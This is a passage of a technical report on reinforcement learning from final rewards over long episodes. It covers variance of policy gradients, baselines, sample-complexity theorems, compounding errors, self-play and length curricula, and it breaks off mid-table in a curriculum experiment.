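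Suppose a coding agent earns a quarter of a point for each of four subtasks. With the full return, the agent's edits in the last subtask get more credit if it was lucky in the first three. The credit for those edits depends only on the last quarter-point if the agent is trained with reward-to-go instead.

Li and colleagues calculate how much reward-to-go reduces variance when each of $T$ moves has its own independent reward with variance $\sigma^2$. If every move is weighted by the full return, the weight has variance $T\sigma^2$. Reward-to-go counts only the rewards from move $t$ onward, so the variance falls to $(T-t+1)\sigma^2$. In a 40-move episode, this is $40\sigma^2$ for the first move and $\sigma^2$ for the last, and the average is about half the original variance. If the only reward comes at the end, reward-to-go doesn't reduce the variance, because every move comes before that reward.

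Halving the noise helps, but the reduction is the same factor at any episode length. Discounting can reduce the noise further. If each move affects only the next ten rewards, a learner that ignores all later ones faces a variance of about $10\sigma^2$, whether the episode has 40 moves or 1,000. Salimans and colleagues consider discounting critical to the success of policy gradients on Atari. Discounting introduces bias when actions have lasting effects, as with a key that opens a safe a month later. It also works badly when the only reward comes at the end. With a discount of 1% per move, the first of 40 moves receives 68% of the reward, but the first of 1,000 receives 0.004%.

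### One useful move in 30,000

In the interview, Jang describes two equally strong Go players who play 100 games of 300 moves. Player A wins 51 of them, including one that it wins because it happens to try a better move than usual. All the other moves are ordinary play. A learner that imitates the winners therefore has 30,000 moves to learn from, only one of which is worth learning.

We can't tell from a 51–49 score whether A improved. Two identical players would finish at least that far apart in 92% of 100-game matches. Even if A's true win rate had risen from 50% to 51%, it would take about 10,000 games for the difference to reach two standard errors.

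With a baseline of 0.5, the useful move gets +0.5, like the other 299 moves in its game. If the updates from all 30,000 moves are equally large and point in unrelated directions, they add up to a random step of about $0.5\sqrt{30{,}000} \approx 87$, or 173 times the size of the useful move's update. Jang says an ideal learner would discard every move but that one. He thinks the method could still work with millions of games if the learner could mask out the neutral moves. AlphaGo avoided the problem by using tree search to find a better target for every move.

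### How many episodes it takes to notice a move

The ordinary moves add noise to the update, but how hard is it to tell that one particular move helps? Suppose the agent wins about half its episodes, and a certain move changes the win probability by $d$. The learner compares $n$ episodes with the move against $n$ without it. Each win rate has a variance of about $0.25/n$, so the difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For $d$ to equal two standard errors,

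$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{2}{d^2}$$

The number of moves doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only if $d$ depends on it.

| Effect of the move | $d$ at 40 moves | Episodes with the move | $d$ at 1,000 moves | Episodes with the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive move | 0.2 | 50 | 0.2 | 50 |
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 0.16 | 80 | 0.03 | 2,000 |
| $1/T$ | 0.025 | 3,200 | 0.001 | 2,000,000 |

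In each case the learner also needs an equal number of episodes without the move. Making the episode 25 times longer multiplies the number of episodes needed by 1, 25 or 625, depending on how the outcome is spread over the moves.

When many moves contribute equally to the outcome, each should have an effect of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Over an episode, the win probability moves from its starting value $P$ to 0 or 1. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) proves that the squared changes along the way add up, on average, to $P(1-P)$. For an even game, this total is 0.25 regardless of length. If $T$ moves contribute equally to it, each shifts the win probability up or down by about $0.5/\sqrt{T}$, so a good choice and a bad one differ by about $1/\sqrt{T}$. The difference is similar, about $0.8/\sqrt{T}$, in a task the agent passes by getting more than half its moves right.

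The same total variance of 0.25 limits the number of decisive moves. If two equally likely moves differ by 0.2 in their probability of success, choosing between them shifts that probability by 0.1 either way and accounts for 0.01 of the variance. An episode can therefore contain at most about 25 such choices on average, even if it has 1,000 moves.

If an agent passes with a probability equal to the share of moves it gets right, each of the $T$ moves changes its chance of passing by $1/T$. In a 1,000-move episode, one more correct move raises that chance by a tenth of a percentage point. The moves together then account for only $1/T$ of the variance in the outcome, and chance accounts for the rest. Effects can shrink even faster when every step must succeed. For such tasks, *h1* (2025) finds that the signal for one step falls in proportion to the success rate of the whole chain.

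Learning is harder than the formula suggests in some ways. At $2/d^2$ episodes, the measured difference exceeds two standard errors only about half the time. The learner also doesn't know which move to test. Among 1,000 useless moves, about 46 would differ by at least two standard errors by chance, compared with about 2 among 40. A stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% raises the number of episodes needed from 50 to about 130 for 40 moves and 206 for 1,000. So length has a small effect on the number of episodes needed, even with one decisive move. Each longer episode also takes 25 times as many moves to play. And in chess the same position rarely recurs after the opening, so the learner has to recognise similar moves in different positions before it can compare anything.

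In another way, the formula is too pessimistic, because a learner can improve without identifying any single good move. A gradient step adds up many small adjustments, and it helps on average if they are right slightly more often than wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate how closely an update matches the direction of the true gradient. In small batches, this match improves with the square root of the number of episodes, so even a batch far too small to identify one good move allows some progress.

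### Turns that make no difference

The comparison of win rates treats each move separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so noise from an irrelevant move can disturb what the network has learned about a decisive one. Pernot and Retault (2026) study this effect in *Drowning in Routine* and call the share of turns that can affect the result the decision density, $\rho$. A coding agent's decision about whether a bug is in the parser or the optimiser affects the result, but once it has decided to look at the failing tests, it hardly matters whether it runs all of them or just one.

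Turns that make no difference add nothing to the average gradient, but they still add noise when the whole episode shares one multiplier. A learner given the exact advantage of each turn would multiply the gradients of these turns by zero. Pernot and Retault show that this learner's signal-to-noise ratio, the average update divided by its standard deviation, is higher by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

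They tested this in a maze of doors where they could add irrelevant turns between the choices that mattered. Exact advantages gave 2.3 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single multiplier per episode when there were no irrelevant turns, and 17.4 times when there were 50 after each real choice. The effect on training was much smaller. The learner with one multiplier per episode was just as fast when every turn mattered, and took about twice as many training steps when only one turn in 51 did. In that second comparison, the other learner estimated its advantages from extra rollouts.

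Nobody has measured $\rho$ for a real coding agent, and Pernot and Retault treat their formula as an upper limit on the gain. Errors in the estimated advantages bring the noise back, as does any small difference that a supposedly irrelevant turn makes. If the model is almost certain what to do on routine turns, those turns produce little noise to begin with.

### Is the signal 100 times worse over 100 turns?

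Zhang estimates in a survey that spreading one pass/fail reward over 100 turns leaves each action with about a hundredth of the signal-to-noise ratio of single-turn reasoning. The estimate assumes that total variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, $T$. But noise is the square root of variance, so 100 times the variance means 10 times the noise. This increase also applies to the whole update, not to each action. The term for one action contains the result only once, and its variance need not grow at all as the episode gets longer.

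For a single action, the answer again depends on $d$. If one turn is decisive, its signal is as clear among 100 turns as it would be alone. If effects shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the signal is 10 times weaker over 100 turns and the learner needs 100 times as many episodes. If they shrink as $1/T$, the signal is 100 times weaker and the learner needs 10,000 times as many. Zhang's figure therefore matches the weakening of the signal when effects shrink as $1/T$, or the increase in episodes when they shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but it is not a general rule. According to a later passage of the same survey, no multiplier based on length alone applies everywhere, because the variance also depends on the baseline, on how the actions' gradients vary together and on which episodes the policy produces.

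Another problem with the comparison to single-turn reasoning is that the reasoning is a single move only if each turn is counted as a move, and one turn can contain 10,000 tokens.

### What baselines and larger groups repair

A baseline reduces the size of the multiplier. Without one, a reward of 0 or 1 has an average square of $q$, where $q$ is the pass rate. Subtracting a baseline of $q$ from the reward reduces this to $q(1-q)$. At a pass rate of 90%, the noise variance per move falls from about 0.9 to 0.09, in units of the average squared length of $S_t$. At 50% it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and at 10% it hardly changes, from 0.1 to 0.09. The baseline does not change how the noise grows with $T$ in any of these cases.

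GRPO uses one baseline for the whole episode, and *From Outcomes to Actions* points out that this becomes inaccurate at later turns. After White loses the bishop and the chance of winning drops to 10%, a baseline of 0.5 still leaves an average squared multiplier of 0.25 on every remaining move. The correct baseline, 0.10, would reduce this to 0.09. Even a perfect baseline doesn't remove the noise from luck after the move. To remove it, the learner would have to use the change in win probability after each move as that move's multiplier. The squares of those changes add up to 0.25 on average over an even game of any length, so the noise would stop growing with $T$, but the learner would need accurate value estimates.

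Li and colleagues improved the baseline without training a value network. At each token position, they averaged the group's rewards, giving more weight to answers that had accumulated more gradient noise up to that point. On mathematics problems, groups of 4 answers then did about as well as groups of 32, and training used 66% to 68% fewer tokens. They also tested answers of up to 16,000 tokens and 10 turns, which is still far shorter than a typical bug fix. A method by He and colleagues keeps the same baseline but gives longer answers less weight. On an arithmetic puzzle, it took 375 steps to reach the accuracy that the method it builds on reached in 1,000.

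Larger groups reduce noise by averaging over more rollouts. Doubling the number of independent rollouts halves the variance of the update, so if variance grows linearly with the number of moves, an episode of 1,000 moves needs 25 times as many rollouts as one of 40 for an equally noisy update. If the average gradient also shrinks as episodes get longer, the longer episode needs even more rollouts.

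Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, which trains a value network, on Pendulum, a simulated balancing task with a single final reward. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When PPO relied heavily on its value network, GRPO needed 4 episodes per update to overtake it when episodes lasted 5 moves, 256 when they lasted 25, and about 65,000 when they lasted 200. These thresholds don't measure noise alone, because they also reflect errors in PPO's value estimates, which larger batches cannot remove. With language models, GRPO matched a PPO that relied only lightly on its value network at 256 attempts per update on single-turn mathematics and at 2,048 on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, though they trained only once per setting on the command-line tasks.

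For the average bug fix of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, measuring an effect of $1/\sqrt{64}$ takes 128 attempts with a particular choice and 128 without it, or about 34 million tokens on one bug. Each bug needs fewer attempts if the same choice, such as whether to run the tests first, comes up in many bugs, because attempts at different bugs then count towards the same comparison.

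## When a final reward is enough, and when it is not

An agent needs those 34 million tokens if it learns by comparing attempts that share a choice with attempts that lack it. A better method might learn more from the same results. Theorists therefore ask how many episodes any learner would need if it saw only final rewards, and how many if it saw a reward for every move. Papers from 2025 and 2026 find that learning from final rewards alone takes anywhere from about the same number of episodes to exponentially more. Their results differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the task. This report uses $T$ for the number of moves, which the papers write as $H$.

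### Working out step rewards from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) assumes that every move earns its own reward but the learner sees only the sum. For example, a coding agent might make three yes-or-no choices in each attempt, where a "no" earns nothing.

| Attempt | Ran the tests first | Kept the edit small | Reran the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
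| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.4 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |

If the three choices earn $x$, $y$ and $z$, then $x+y=0.5$, $x+z=0.4$ and $y+z=0.3$. Adding the equations and halving the result gives $x+y+z=0.6$, so $x=0.3$, $y=0.2$ and $z=0.1$. The agent has never made all three good choices in one attempt, but it can now predict that doing so would earn 0.6. If a "no" could also earn something, the agent would need a fourth attempt and could recover only the difference between yes and no at each step, which is all it needs to choose.

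Real totals are noisy, and an agent meets far more than three situations. The learner therefore looks for the reward function whose sums come closest to the totals of $n$ episodes:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t^i,a_t^i) - R^i\Big)^2$$

It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of episodes and trains on that batch with any algorithm that requires a reward at every step.

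### Coverage

This works only if the data contain enough examples of the moves that the new policy will make. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures this. It is the largest value, over all moves in all states, of how often the new policy makes the move divided by how often the old policy did. For example, if the old policy chooses between yes and no by flipping a coin and the new policy always chooses yes, then $C=2$.

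A stricter measure compares whole episodes. The coin-flipping agent produces yes-yes-yes one time in eight, which gives a ratio of 8. With 40 choices, $C$ is still 2, but the ratio for whole episodes is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller number is the one that counts. If no episode can earn more than 1 in total, then with high probability

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

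$J(\pi)$ is the true expected return of the new policy, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is its estimate from the fitted rewards. $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. To predict the return to within $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $T^3C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, multiplied by the logarithm in the bound.

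The result is surprising because errors can cancel. Suppose the fitted rewards overrate White's move 9 by 0.2 and underrate move 23 by 0.2. Every predicted total is still correct, and the mistake appears only when a new policy keeps the first move and drops the second. The proof shows that this cannot happen with well-covered positions. What happens after a given position does not depend on how the game reached it. If the errors before that position differed from game to game, the errors after it could not cancel them every time, and some predicted totals would be wrong. The errors before any well-covered position must therefore be nearly the same in every game that reaches it, so they cannot accumulate under a policy that stays among such positions.

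Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice "likely stems from algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties". REINFORCE and GRPO may well have such limitations, since neither fits a reward to each step. But the theorem also allows a real gap, because it treats two learners as equivalent even if the amounts of data they need differ by a power of $T$. For a bug fix of 64 turns, $T^3$ is about 260,000, and for 131,000 tokens it is about $2\times10^{15}$.

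Language models raise another difficulty, because a model's state is everything in its context so far. Only one sequence of moves leads to each state, so the two measures of coverage are the same. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that choose token by token.

Even so, coverage need not get worse as episodes get longer. Suppose the computer always responds in the same way to the same actions, and the agent passes with probability $q$. A policy that produced only the agent's successful attempts, in the same proportions, would make each of them $1/q$ times as likely. Its coverage coefficient is therefore $1/q$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 100 at a pass rate of 1%, whether an attempt takes 40 tokens or 131,000. One version of Jia and colleagues' theorem requires coverage of only the best policy, so for a language model the pass rate matters more than the length.

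### When the learner has to explore

That theorem assumes the data already exist, but in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that has to collect its own. They replace $C$ with coverability, the smallest coverage coefficient that any data could achieve for all the policies under consideration. The number of episodes the learner needs is then about $T^3/\varepsilon^2$ times the coverability times a measure of its candidate functions' complexity. This is within a factor of about $T$ of what a comparable algorithm needs when it sees the reward at every step, and Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of feedback almost equivalent in this case.

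Their learner can't simply fit the rewards first and explore afterwards. Chen and colleagues give an example with two moves, where only the second matters:

| | First move | Second move, option A | Second move, option B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival explanation | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that has tried only B sees a total of 0.39, which fits both rows. If it adopts the rival explanation, it rates B best, never tries A and so never gets the data that would correct it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses the rewards and the values together, selecting the combination that predicts the highest total while still fitting the data. Here the true explanation predicts the highest total, 0.40, so the learner tries A.

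They also construct a task in which learning from final rewards takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. The learner has to find a hidden direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, and its first move is to pick a direction. The reward for that move rises as the pick gets closer to the hidden direction, while the reward for the second move falls by the same amount. The total is therefore 2/3 for every wrong direction, however close, and 7/9 for the right one. A learner that sees both rewards can tell how close its pick was and needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If it sees only the total, it has to try the possible directions one by one, and with 100 dimensions there can be about 640 million of them.

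No data could cover that many directions evenly, so the coverability is very large and the example doesn't contradict the positive result. The episode has only two moves, and the difficulty comes from the number of options at the first, so the example also isn't evidence that longer episodes need more rewards.

### The price of a single score

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compare how many episodes a learner needs when it sees one total score per episode and when it sees a reward at each of $T$ steps. They assume a fixed dataset and a score that is the sum of the step rewards. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so an episode can earn up to $T$ points. With good coverage, and ignoring logarithms, about $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are both sufficient and necessary for a learner that sees only the total to get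 within $\varepsilon$ points of the best policy. For learners that see a reward at every step, they cite a known lower bound of $T^3/\varepsilon^2$. They conclude that learning from a single score increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of $T$.

The fourth power comes from a very simple task. At each of $T$ steps the learner picks one of two actions, and one of them earns slightly more, by a gap $\Delta$. Getting a fixed share of the steps wrong costs about $T\Delta$ points, so to get within $\varepsilon$ the learner has to notice a gap of about $\varepsilon/T$. But the final score is all or nothing. It is $T$ with a probability equal to the share of the available points that the episode earned, and otherwise 0, so its noise is of size $T$. Detecting a gap of $\varepsilon/T$ against that noise takes about

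$$\left(\frac{T}{\varepsilon/T}\right)^2 = \frac{T^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Nothing else about the task is hard. The next state is always the same, and the data contain both actions equally often.

The power of $T$ depends on how one measures error. Being 10 points short matters much more when the maximum is 40 than when it is 1,000. If $\alpha$ is the error as a share of the maximum, then $\varepsilon = \alpha T$, and two powers of $T$ cancel.

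| What the learner sees | Episodes, error in points | From 40 to 1,000 moves | Episodes, error as a share | From 40 to 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 390,625 times as many | $T^2/\alpha^2$ | 625 times as many |
| Reward at every move (lower bound) | $T^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 15,625 times as many | $T/\alpha^2$ | 25 times as many |

An agent that passes with a probability equal to the share of moves it gets right faces essentially the same task, and the factor there is also 625. The $T^2$ in the table is not directly comparable with the $T^3$ in the earlier papers by Jia and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, because a single move there can be worth the whole return, while here no move can be worth more than $1/T$ of the maximum.

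On either scale, the two rows differ by a factor of $T$, so at 1,000 moves the learner with only final rewards needs 1,000 times as many episodes. But each episode in the second row comes with $T$ rewards. If a learner can reach the $T^3$ bound, both kinds of learner use about $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ rewards in total, and the learner with final rewards plays many more moves to get them. How much that matters depends on whether moves or rewards take more resources to produce.

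### When every step must succeed

Partial credit makes all of this possible. Suppose the coding agent in the first table received a reward of 1 for three yeses and 0 otherwise. All three attempts would score 0, and the agent would learn only that those three of the eight combinations fail.

Ren and Xie prove that tasks of this kind with $T$ steps can require on the order of $2^T$ episodes. In their example, each step has two possible actions, one of them right, and the data come from choosing between them by coin flip. All the actions in an episode are right with probability $2^{-T}$, and every other episode scores 0, no matter how many of its actions were right. For 40 steps, a learner needs at least 275 billion episodes to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8. If each step were labeled right or wrong, one episode would be enough, because either label identifies the right action when there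 are only two.

$C$ is only 2 in this example, so good coverage of single moves does not help when the outcome is a product instead of a sum. The product can be rewritten as a sum if the state includes the whole history, with the last move receiving the entire reward and all the others receiving zero. But the coverage coefficient then rises to $2^T$, so the exponential dependence on $T$ comes from the coverage instead of the objective.

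It is also a problem for learners that begin by guessing. By contrast, an agent that already passes half the time has a coefficient of 2 for its own successes, even if a single mistake would have ruined each of them.

In many tasks, the rule that combines step rewards into a final score lies between a sum and a product. Ren and Xie measure how much the final score blurs differences in step rewards, and how much more is lost when the learner plans backwards from the end. If both losses stay moderate, the number of episodes needed grows as a power of $T$. Their method requires the learner to know the combining rule.

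Giving partial credit on an all-or-nothing task creates a different problem, as Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon*. Suppose one policy always gets 99 of 100 steps right, and therefore always fails. Another gets all 100 right half the time and 50 right the other half. The first averages 99 correct steps and the second 75, so rewarding each correct step favors the policy that never succeeds. Emadi suggests rewarding the number of correct steps at first, because it is easier to learn from, and shifting weight to complete success as the policy improves.

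Emadi examined 50 solutions by a language model to GSM8K math problems. Eight (16%) had a wrong answer even though an automatic check rated at least 80% of their steps correct, and in six of those eight it rated every step correct. A solution whose steps are all correct should have the right answer, so those six mostly show that the check missed errors. It tested whether the arithmetic was consistent and could not detect when the model had misread the problem.

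### How far back a final result can reach

Emadi's main theorem concerns distance from the end. The model covers factory lines as well as chains of reasoning. An item passes through a series of states, and different states can lead to the same next state, which makes it harder to tell what happened earlier. Let $\Delta^2$ be the statistical difference that an error at step $t$ makes immediately, measured by a quantity called the χ² divergence. At most a share $\eta$ of this difference survives each later step, so at most $\eta^{T-t}\Delta^2$ is left at the end. To detect the error from final results, a learner needs roughly

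$$n \ge \frac{1}{\eta^{T-t}\Delta^2}$$

episodes. Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon, the furthest back from the end that $n$ episodes can reach:

$$T_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, where $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and the factory tests 10,000 finished wafers. The horizon is $\ln 2{,}000 / \ln(1/0.85) = 7.60 / 0.1625$, or about 47 steps. That falls short of the earliest stages, so the line needs an inspection somewhere in the middle. With $\eta = 0.90$ the horizon is 72 steps and the final test is enough. More data helps little. At $\eta = 0.85$, doubling the number of wafers adds about four steps. Reaching back 40 steps takes about 3,300 episodes, and 1,000 steps takes about $10^{71}$.

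For a pass/fail result, this is the earlier formula $n = 2/d^2$, where the effect $d$ shrinks exponentially with distance from the end of the episode. How much this matters depends on why $d$ shrinks.

Later steps sometimes repair the damage done by earlier ones. In the wafer example, a step 47 stages before the end changes the chance of success by at most half a percentage point. If every step began with the same signal, all the steps before that one would together add about 6 points, however long the line, so a learner that ignores them loses only a little.

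In other tasks, every step must succeed, so a correct early step affects the final reward only when nothing goes wrong afterwards. The learner still has to get the early step right to succeed reliably. As it improves at the later steps, $\eta$ rises and the horizon extends to earlier steps.

This distinction also explains how Emadi's theorem fits with that of Jia and colleagues. Emadi attributes the difference to coverage, which gets exponentially worse with length when each step may fail. That is right when failures are permanent, because states without an error become rare, but it doesn't explain the cases where damage heals. Emadi's simulations used chains of ten states that mix evenly, so data spread over all ten could underrepresent any state by at most a factor of ten. Both theorems hold there because Jia and colleagues' is about finding a policy whose total return is nearly the best,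 while Emadi's is about detecting the effect of one step, even if that effect is tiny.

The simulations agreed with the formula. With $\eta = 0.7$ and 1,000 episodes per hypothesis, a simple classifier identified an error 89% of the time at one step from the end and did no better than chance at about 23 steps, close to the predicted limit of 26. But the simulations used chains with a preset $\eta$, and Emadi did not measure $\eta$ in a language model, so the proposal that this decay explains why value networks fail on early steps remains a hypothesis.

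### Parallel rollouts

Sampling several rollouts from the same starting point gives the learner more results, but Emadi argues that they are worth less than they appear to be. If the results of any two rollouts have correlation $\rho$, then $W$ of them reduce noise only as much as

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This can never exceed $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, even 500 rollouts count as about 5. In the GSM8K experiment the correlation was about 0.49, and 16 rollouts per problem counted as 2.2.

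This limit probably has little bearing on GRPO. Some GSM8K problems are easy for a model and others are hard, so two attempts at the same problem tend to have the same result, and a correlation of 0.49 across problems is to be expected. But for any given problem, separately sampled attempts are independent, as Emadi's own assumptions imply. GRPO computes its baseline from attempts at a single problem, so the correlation caused by differences in difficulty does not arise. The limit does apply when a developer wants to know how a model performs across all problems. In that case, the developer would learn more from new problems than from more attempts at the old ones.

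A weaker version of the argument still holds. Running more independent rollouts increases $n$, but the critical horizon grows only logarithmically with $n$. At $\eta = 0.85$, multiplying $n$ by 16 extends the horizon by 17 steps.

### How many checkpoints a long episode needs

The decay starts over at each intermediate check, so an error has to remain visible only until the next one. The step furthest from the next check is the hardest to judge. Emadi proves that checks should be evenly spaced if the signal fades at a constant rate, and otherwise closer together where it fades fastest.

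For every step to be learnable, the gap between checks cannot exceed $T_{\text{crit}}$. If the number of episodes the learner can run grows as a power of $T$, then $T_{\text{crit}}$ grows as $\log T$, and the number of checks must grow at least as fast as $T/\log T$. The table applies the formula to the wafer figures, first with 10,000 episodes at every length and then with $T^2$ episodes. The final result counts as one of the signals.

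| Moves | Signals, with 10,000 episodes | Per 1,000 moves | Signals, with $T^2$ episodes | Per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 22 | 14 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 2,174 | 22 | 764 | 8 |

So a longer episode needs many more signals, but the number per move stays nearly constant or slowly falls. Even under assumptions unfavorable to final rewards, the theorem does not support the claim that reward density has to rise. Counting tokens instead of turns would not change this, because there would be more moves but each would lose less of the signal, so the number of checks would be about the same.

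### Which assumptions hold in chess, coding and research

Chess suits final rewards well. The board shows everything that matters about the past, apart from the history needed for a few rules on castling and repetition, and a player can make several mistakes and still win. A mistake's effect lasts longer against a strong opponent, who will keep an extra bishop until the end, than against a beginner, who may soon give it back. The main weakness is poor coverage, because positions rarely recur after the opening. But a program can easily produce more games by playing against itself, so the extra factor of $T$ is manageable.

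Even when every test must pass, a coding agent doesn't have to get every turn right. It can edit the wrong file, read the error message and undo the change, so fixing a bug is more forgiving than opening a combination lock with 64 dials. Because the state is the whole transcript, the pass rate largely determines coverage, so final rewards should work for bugs that the model already fixes fairly often. At a pass rate of one in a million, the coverage coefficient is a million and the task is close to a combination lock. Scoring the share of tests that pass makes the result closer to a sum, provided that the tests check parts of the program that can work separately.

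Research meets the fewest of these conditions. An early error, such as test data leaking into a training set, can invalidate every later experiment, and a later failure may hide it. The final verdict is also often uncertain, and Emadi shows that a noisy verdict shortens the critical horizon. Above all, research provides few episodes. If the 10,000 wafers in the earlier calculation are replaced with 50 projects and the other figures stay the same, the horizon is 14 steps. With five projects, it is zero. Intermediate checks save the most time when each attempt takes days, because carrying out the steps then takes far longer than scoring them.

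## Long tasks that almost never succeed, and learning from shorter ones

A developer can keep the single final reward for a long episode and make the agent more likely to earn it, instead of adding intermediate checks. This helps because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that all fail.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the episode. It then succeeds over $T$ steps with probability $p^T$.

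| Reliability per step | 40 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 96% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A learner that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. If it samples rollouts in groups of 32, only about one group in 720 contains a success.

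The last column uses a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

$$T_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score.

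### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

Real agents can recover from some errors. If the agent in the first row notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage. Its chance of success over 1,000 steps then rises from 0.004% to 37%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take.

Failures also depend heavily on the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, and if every task had a 50% success rate, all six runs would agree only about 3% of the time. Much of the variation in success therefore probably comes from whether the agent can do a given task at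 all, and more rollouts won't help much with the tasks it can't do.

Difficulty also does not rise steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, an agent that passed 97% of the 2-minute tasks would pass only 63% of the 30-minute ones.

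Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This requires no planning, and Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. When the researchers put wrong answers into a model's record of earlier turns, it made more mistakes later, and larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. One explanation the researchers offer is that reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at the task, whereas pretraining teaches it to continue a text consistently, even if that means making more mistakes.

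### Why self-play avoids the problem

When a chess program plays a copy of itself, both sides make mistakes at the same rate, and one side's win is the other's loss. Its average score is therefore exactly ½, whether games last 40 moves or 400. As the program improves, so does its opponent. Even two players who move at random produce a winner in Go, so a program can learn from its first game.

Game results that average ½ can still be uninformative. Two strong chess programs, for example, may draw nearly every game, so the result hardly varies. Go largely avoids draws by giving White a bonus that includes half a point.

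Shorter games can help even with self-play. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang suggests starting with about 50,000 random games on a 9×9 board. A network can learn to judge positions fairly well from these, and much of what it learns transfers to the full 19×19 board.

A bug doesn't get easier when the agent is weaker, so two equally incompetent agents will both fail to fix it. Developers can compare two failed fixes, or two failed research projects, only if they have a judge who can tell which came closer to succeeding. In coding and research, developers have to control the pass rate themselves by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty.

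### What pretraining supplies

Choosing such tasks requires a model that can already solve some of them. An untrained model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens finds a one-token answer once in 100,000 attempts on average, and a two-token answer once in 10 billion. Pretraining makes success far more likely. Training on human games did the same for the first version of AlphaGo, and Jang still recommends starting with them, although later Go programs learned without them.

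Pretraining helps less as tasks get longer. Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model with some training after pretraining, solved 83% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It solved only 3.6% of tasks made of five such problems in a row, each depending on the one before, and none of the tasks made of eight. Pass rates that low also limit the information in each result.

### Chaining short problems into long ones

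A curriculum begins with tasks that the model can sometimes solve and moves on to harder ones as it improves. Those figures for Qwen come from *h1*, in which Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues built a curriculum over length from GSM8K problems. They chained the problems by using each answer as a number in the next question. One chain goes like this:

1. Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? (10 dollars)
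2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, and her family gives her another 45 dollars. How much more does she need? (5 dollars)
3. James writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends, twice a week. How many pages does he write in a year? (1,040)

The model sees the whole chain at once and writes a single response. It earns a reward only if the last answer is correct.

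Qwen solved 83% of single problems, so if its errors were independent, it would have solved 57% of chains of three and 39% of chains of five. It solved 20% and 3.6%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to skills that single problems don't teach, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Some of the gap may instead come from how the chains were built, because substituting new numbers into a familiar problem can make it harder even on its own.

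They used a variant of GRPO to train the model for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Three other runs used the same amount of computation without the curriculum. The table gives the percentage of test chains solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
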